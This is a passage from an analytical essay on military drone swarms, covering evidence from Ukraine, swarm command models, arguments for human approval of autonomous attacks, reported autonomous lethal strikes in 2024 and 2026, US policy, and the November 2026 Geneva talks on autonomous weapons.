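That was the position in early 2024. In August 2025, after interviewing at least a hundred experts, Bates and Quick had still seen no evidence of a true swarm anywhere. Their definition is stricter than Scharre's. The drones must keep a shared picture of the battle up to date and decide together what to do, with no central controller and no leader, so a hundred drones under one operator don't count. Bates runs a company that sells software for this kind of coordination, so she has a commercial interest in a definition that rules out existing products.

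Their distinction has practical consequences. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. In one, each drone chooses its own target, and in the other, the drones divide the targets among themselves. If 500 drones each choose one of 500 targets at random, about 184 targets get no attacker, because others get two or more. Dividing up the targets avoids this waste. A central controller could also divide them, but only until the enemy jams the link.

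Ukrainian forces have come closest to using a swarm in combat. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that units had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. Experts generally require at least three drones for a swarm, so these groups qualify by size, though eight drones provide little mass. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of military robotics, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a swarm existed but had not yet been combined. He doubted whether the drones could adapt when a target moved or conditions changed.

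Russia was no further ahead in July 2026, according to Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare. *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes him calling swarm software "not combat proven yet". Pavlenko counts only software that coordinates an attack with no operator involved, which may be why Swarmer's missions didn't change his mind.

He also explained why mass is less effective without coordination. Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones at once, but they fly 200 km and don't arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react. A Shahed takes over an hour to fly that far, so a 5% difference in speed puts two drones more than three minutes apart. Such gaps weaken saturation, as in the example of the ship that could reload between two waves.

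Newspapers often call these attacks swarms anyway, and in August Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) called "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war.

The reports from late 2026 show more automation, but not yet swarming. In November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) described a system for delivering cargo at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans collision-free routes for a group of drones. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one for the final minutes. One battalion, among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month.

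This is close to Scharre's mission-level control, and it eases the shortage of operators that worried him. But the ministry's description doesn't suggest that the drones reassign tasks when one is lost. The same month, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed Russian claims that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots into one assault. That would be a notable number, but it wouldn't show that the robots cooperated. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, but this doesn't show cooperation either.

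Mass has therefore arrived before swarming, which Scharre's argument gave no reason to expect. He thought a large fleet would need too many operators unless the machines coordinated. But a Shahed can follow a route programmed before launch, so it needs no pilot in flight, and both armies have used large numbers of pilots to fly smaller drones. Even the interceptor crews mostly fly by hand. One commander told C4ISRNET that AI features were nice but sometimes didn't work.

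### Do numbers change who wins?

If both sides can buy the same drones, their advantages may cancel out. Pettyjohn thought this had happened in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops were the first to crash small racing drones into Russian vehicles, with pilots steering by video from an onboard camera. Russia copied the weapon in time to use it against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. Because much of the technology was commercial, neither side could keep it from the other, and she concluded that drones had given neither a decisive edge.

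She also judged that small drones could not replace artillery, because they carry much less explosive. More recent evidence weakens that finding. By March 2026 the same interceptor commander said strike drones made 60 to 70% of confirmed hits on Russian troops and equipment, although a drone commander may favour his own weapon.

Pettyjohn's evidence strongly supports Scharre on one point, his recommendation that armies treat drones as replaceable. When jamming brought down commercial drones, both armies bought more of them instead of paying to protect each one.

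If both sides built swarms, the balance between them would stay the same, but surprise would become much more valuable, at least until both improved their defences. Hughes's salvo equation, which Davis applied to cheap drones, shows why. Suppose two fleets of ten ships face each other, each ship can fire four accurate missiles and stop three, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo from one fleet then puts (40 − 30) / 2 = 5 enemy ships out of action. If both fleets double their missiles but not their defences, the result is (80 − 30) / 2 = 25, which is more than enough to disable all ten. The fleets are still equally equipped, but whichever fires first now wins outright.

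Copying a design is also easier than matching an enemy's factories. China makes about 70% of the world's commercial drones, according to The Cipher Brief, and Bendett thought it could build tens of millions of military ones, while Russia and Ukraine build millions. Lanchester's square law would magnify such an advantage in numbers. The cancelling-out that Pettyjohn saw in Ukraine may depend on both sides being able to produce drones on a similar scale, which might not be the case in a war over Taiwan.

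Organisation may also give one side a lead. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) reported in November that Russia was building a separate drone branch of its forces, with a single digital network. It predicted that the side that turns combat experience into standard practice faster will win, much as Scharre had expected.

So far, cheap drones seem to have done more to help weaker forces keep fighting than to win wars. Ukraine has used them to hold off a larger army, and the Houthis used them to impose heavy costs on a navy they could not defeat.

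### The American response

Scharre had warned about enemy swarms, but Iran and the Houthis put the US military under pressure with mass alone. The Pentagon had foreseen the threat but bought little to counter it. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that the Army ordered just 172 Coyotes in 2022 and 203 in 2023. The Pentagon also spent $3.3 billion over ten years on lasers and microwave weapons without getting one into full operational use. Microwaves remain the most promising defence against a real swarm, because one pulse can hit many drones. In a 2025 test, the Leonidas system brought down 49 quadcopters at once, but its short range makes it a last line of defence.

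On the attacking side, the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to bring new technology, including swarming drones, into service faster. A related programme pays companies to develop software for coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of uninhabited vehicles. These aims closely resemble Scharre's recommendations, but his report may not have inspired them. Work and Brimley had made a similar case before him, and the war in Ukraine gave the Pentagon a more pressing reason to act.

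By March 2026 the Pentagon was in talks to buy interceptor drones from Ukraine, some of them for about $1,000 each.

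## Human control over swarms and the debate on autonomous weapons

A swarm is useful because nobody has to steer each machine, but Scharre wanted people to keep deciding when to use force. Doing both gets harder as the swarm grows. Suppose 60 drones each find a target, and one person takes 20 seconds to approve each attack. The last approval comes after 20 minutes, and a Shahed-136 could fly about 60 km in that time. Twenty people could approve all 60 attacks in a minute, but the force would then need one approver for every three drones, and needing fewer operators was much of the reason for building a swarm.

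Defenders have even less time. If a ship's crew first detects 60 Shaheds 10 km away, the drones arrive in a little over three minutes, enough time for one person to approve nine shots.

Scharre suggested that one person monitor the condition of the vehicles, another set their goals and another approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. This lets the approver concentrate, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions. Approving attacks in batches would, because a commander who identifies a column of 60 tanks makes one decision instead of 60. Batches work much less well when the targets are scattered among civilians, where individual judgement matters most.

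### Four models of command

Scharre described four ways to organise a swarm, from the most centralised to the least:

| Model | How the robots divide the work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Each robot reports to one planner, which gives it a task | Finds a good plan quickly | Needs high bandwidth, and detailed plans can fail when conditions change |
| Hierarchical | "Squad" controllers direct small groups and answer to higher controllers | Moves some decisions closer to the fighting | Still depends on links up the chain |
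| Consensus | Robots vote, or bid for tasks in an auction | Works over low-bandwidth links | May settle on a worse plan |
| Emergent | Each robot reacts to the others or to changes in its surroundings | Needs no direct messages | Can be slow to find the best solution and hard to predict |

Drones that assign targets by auction can fly farther than necessary. For example, drone A might be 2 km from an enemy radar and 3 km from a missile launcher, while drone B is 3 km from the radar and 8 km from the launcher. If a simple auction offers the radar first, A wins because it is nearer, and B has to take the launcher, for a total of 10 km. A central planner that compared both pairings would send A to the launcher and B to the radar, for a total of 6 km. However, the planner needs every drone's position, whereas the auction needs only a few short bids. If the enemy shoots down a drone in a larger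 group, the others can auction its target again.

In an emergent swarm, robots may coordinate by watching one another, as birds in a flock do. They may also leave signals in the environment, which biologists call stigmergy. Radio jamming doesn't stop either method, though Scharre pointed out that smoke could stop robots that rely on seeing one another.

Scharre thought the best swarm would switch control models as conditions changed, using central planning when it had the bandwidth and local decisions when it didn't. People could still influence an emergent swarm by making targets "attractive" and threats "repellent", much as scent guides ants.

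None of these models determines who decides to attack. The central planner may be software, and the robots in an emergent swarm may all hold fire until a person gives permission. If jamming cuts the link to that person, the swarm must either hold fire or act on earlier permission.

### Autonomy in movement and autonomy in attack

People use "autonomy" for three separate things, Scharre argued: how a machine relates to its human controller, how complex it is, and which task it performs. He divided the relationship with the controller into three kinds:

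- With a **human in the loop**, the machine stops and waits for a person before it continues.
- With a **human on the loop**, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can intervene.

A toaster and a landmine are both simple machines that work without human supervision, but the mine's task is far more dangerous. Similarly, letting a drone choose its own route matters much less than letting it choose what to attack. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it both selects and attacks targets without further human action.

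Much of what swarming adds is in movement and sensing, but coordination can also affect the choice of targets. Suppose a person approves a list of 60 targets, and the drones reassign them among themselves after some drones are lost. The swarm has changed which drone attacks which target, but a person still chose every target. If the swarm finds a new vehicle and adds it to the list, the machines have chosen that target. Scharre drew roughly this line in 2015: an aircraft without a radio link could strike its programmed targets, but it would need a human in the loop to attack others it came across.

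As a compromise, keeping a human on the loop offers limited control over a large swarm. If 60 attacks occur within a minute, the supervisor has one second for each. That may be enough time to stop the whole swarm when something is obviously wrong, but not to judge individual targets.

### Why Scharre wanted people to approve attacks

His first reason was that machine intelligence is "brittle". Scharre wrote that a machine may outperform people at a narrow task but fail badly in conditions its programmers didn't anticipate. He allowed that major advances in methods such as neural networks might change this, and those advances have since come.

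Advances in AI weaken Scharre's argument less than one might expect, because the software on a small drone is far more limited than the best AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, wrote in October 2026 that software on a weapon needs to be narrow and well bounded, and that it isn't yet clear what a large language model would add. The Council on Foreign Relations published their article, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

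Even fairly accurate targeting software can make a lot of mistakes when most of the vehicles in an area are civilian. Suppose an area contains 10 military vehicles and 500 civilian ones. The software recognises 90% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military. It would attack nine military vehicles and five civilian ones, so more than a third of its attacks would be errors. A person who checked each target might catch most of these errors.

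Scharre accepted that machines might do better than people at some tasks. He noted that human drivers killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, and that self-driving cars might save many lives even if they sometimes failed where a person would have coped. He wanted to combine humans and machines, as in "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team. That example is now dated, since the best chess programs no longer need a human partner. War is much less orderly than chess, but the advantage of a mixed team could shrink there too.

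Scharre also saw human approval as protection against hijacking. An enemy who broke into a highly autonomous swarm might turn it on friendly forces with a few lines of code. If a person has to authorise each attack, the enemy must also forge the authorisation. Scharre called this a "human firewall". It works only if the intruder can't rewrite the code that checks for approval. It is also easier for the enemy to jam the communications link, which would stop a swarm that needs approval from attacking.

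Finally, Scharre feared that automation would speed up combat until it was "more chaotic, but not more controllable". He developed this idea in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, by comparing such combat to the "flash crash" of May 2010. American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. In a "flash war", each side's machines would react to the other's before anyone could step in, and nobody could suspend the fighting for both sides as a stock exchange can suspend trading.

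The comparison shows how such an escalation could happen, but its likelihood is hard to judge because there is no known case of one. The risk depends largely on what the machines are allowed to attack. Two defensive systems that fire only at incoming drones are less likely to start a war than two swarms allowed to strike bases.

*Army of None* also gives a reason to doubt human approval as a safeguard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the identification and fired, killing both airmen. A person who has little time and only the computer's data to go on may add very little judgement.

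Scharre also makes a moral argument in the book, drawn from his service in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six circled his team's position with some goats while reporting it to the Taliban by radio. By his account, the laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot her because she was taking part in hostilities, but none of them considered it. A machine that followed the law perfectly might have killed her. Scharre nevertheless doubted that a ban on all autonomous weapons would work, and considered narrower measures, such as a ban on those that target people.

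### The attack near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test in which nobody approved the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). In 2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator Mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and no connection to the drones. They later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit one truck.

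Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in which fully autonomous drones reportedly killed people. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it, and the claim comes from a man who sells drones. If he is right, they were probably the first people killed by weapons that selected their own targets.

Several accounts call the ten drones a swarm, but none describes them sharing information, dividing up targets or adjusting to one another. They may have coordinated, since having no link to the operators doesn't rule out links between the drones. However, Scharre's definition of a swarm requires coordination, and the published evidence shows only that ten autonomous weapons were launched together.

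There is also little evidence that the method worked well. Using ten drones to hit about two soldiers and a truck is a modest result, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reported that Kokhanovskyy's company hadn't repeated the trial. One academic inferred from this that keeping people in the loop must be more effective. But Ukraine also bans its drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, which would be reason enough not to repeat the trial. Officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax that rule.

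The first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with AI targeting came on 6 July 2026, when one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026, citing the New York Times). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station. It flew without a link to its operators, failed to clear a building and blew up near sheltering civilians.

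This was a single drone, so swarming did not cause the deaths. Its operators had chosen a place and a type of target, whereas Kokhanovskyy said of the drones near Bakhmut that "everything it sees will be killed". Someone still chose the area and time of that attack, but a drone that attacks everything it sees would also attack soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the laws of war protect.

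### How much control is enough?

Some people think mission-level control can be enough. A commander might limit a swarm to armoured vehicles inside a five-kilometre square, for one hour, with no more than 20 attacks. Armies have long fired missiles they can't call back, and commanders remain responsible for them. Scharre partly agreed. He wrote that even a machine without a radio link stays within limits people have set, but he still wanted people in the loop for the use of force.

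Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that such limits don't give people real control and calls for a binding treaty. International law treats each attack as the result of a particular decision, but an attack by a swarm may result from many interactions between machines. International criminal law also requires intent, so commanders are unlikely to be prosecuted if their weapons unforeseeably kill civilians. If jamming has cut the link, it may be impossible to establish afterwards what the drones detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants states to accept enforceable obligations and companies to be liable for the weapons they build.

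This argument is strongest when a commander can't tell whether the swarm will attack a tank or a bus, because the commander has then lost a great deal of control over the outcome. Not knowing which drone will attack which tank matters much less, and that is the uncertainty emergent coordination causes. Uncertainty about what will be attacked comes mainly from the software that recognises targets, and a single drone can have that problem too. A swarm could make it worse if one drone passed a mistaken identification to the others. The case for limiting which targets machines may choose is therefore stronger than the case against swarms as such.

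The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and it also objects on moral grounds. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. For anyone who agrees, limits on when and where the weapons are used are not enough, however well those limits work.

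Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, proposed a different category in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre. He argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could cause large-scale harm and couldn't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He excluded unarmed swarms and those whose attacks a person must approve.

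Calling such swarms weapons of mass destruction would bring them under a strong existing taboo, but the comparison of scale is doubtful. If each drone could kill two people, a thousand would kill at most 2,000. Conventional bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and few people call bombers weapons of mass destruction. Much larger swarms would make the comparison more plausible. Scharre had also warned that an armed group could load cheap drones with crude chemical or biological agents, but the agent alone would make those drones weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn's point about telling civilians from soldiers is more persuasive, though it applies to autonomous weapons in any number.

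Horowitz and Kahn think the debate relies too much on labels and should ask how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and attacking targets. People use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at threats faster than any person could. Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish software that recommends targets to a commander from the weapon that later attacks them.

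Treating autonomy as a spectrum explains well why the attacks near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia differ, even though neither drone had a link to an operator. But a treaty has to set a limit, and a spectrum doesn't show where to set it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

### American policy

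The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version, so when he defends human judgement he is partly defending a policy he helped write.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve every attack. The 2023 version refined the definitions and strengthened the requirements for testing and review. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defences are exempt, including supervised weapons that protect bases and ships from saturation attacks and target objects, not people. Approving each shot is least practical in these cases, and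 a mistake is usually less likely to kill someone, though one such mistake killed the crew of the Tornado.

In his Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako complained that the directive leaves unclear what "appropriate" means, especially under jamming. He wants the Pentagon to specify when it may take people out of the loop. The directive is also only department policy, so it doesn't bind other countries, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

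### The decision in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the conference of November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a set of rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines.

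Early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the process to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate.

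Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about 2 a.m. the draft still called on countries to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but AFP's report supports the account of the dispute over "negotiate".

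The parties left open whether the eventual instrument will be legally binding. Because they must agree on it by consensus, Russia or the United States could still block binding rules in 2028. Løvold concluded that countries that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could negotiate a treaty faster there, but it wouldn't bind the military powers that refused to join.
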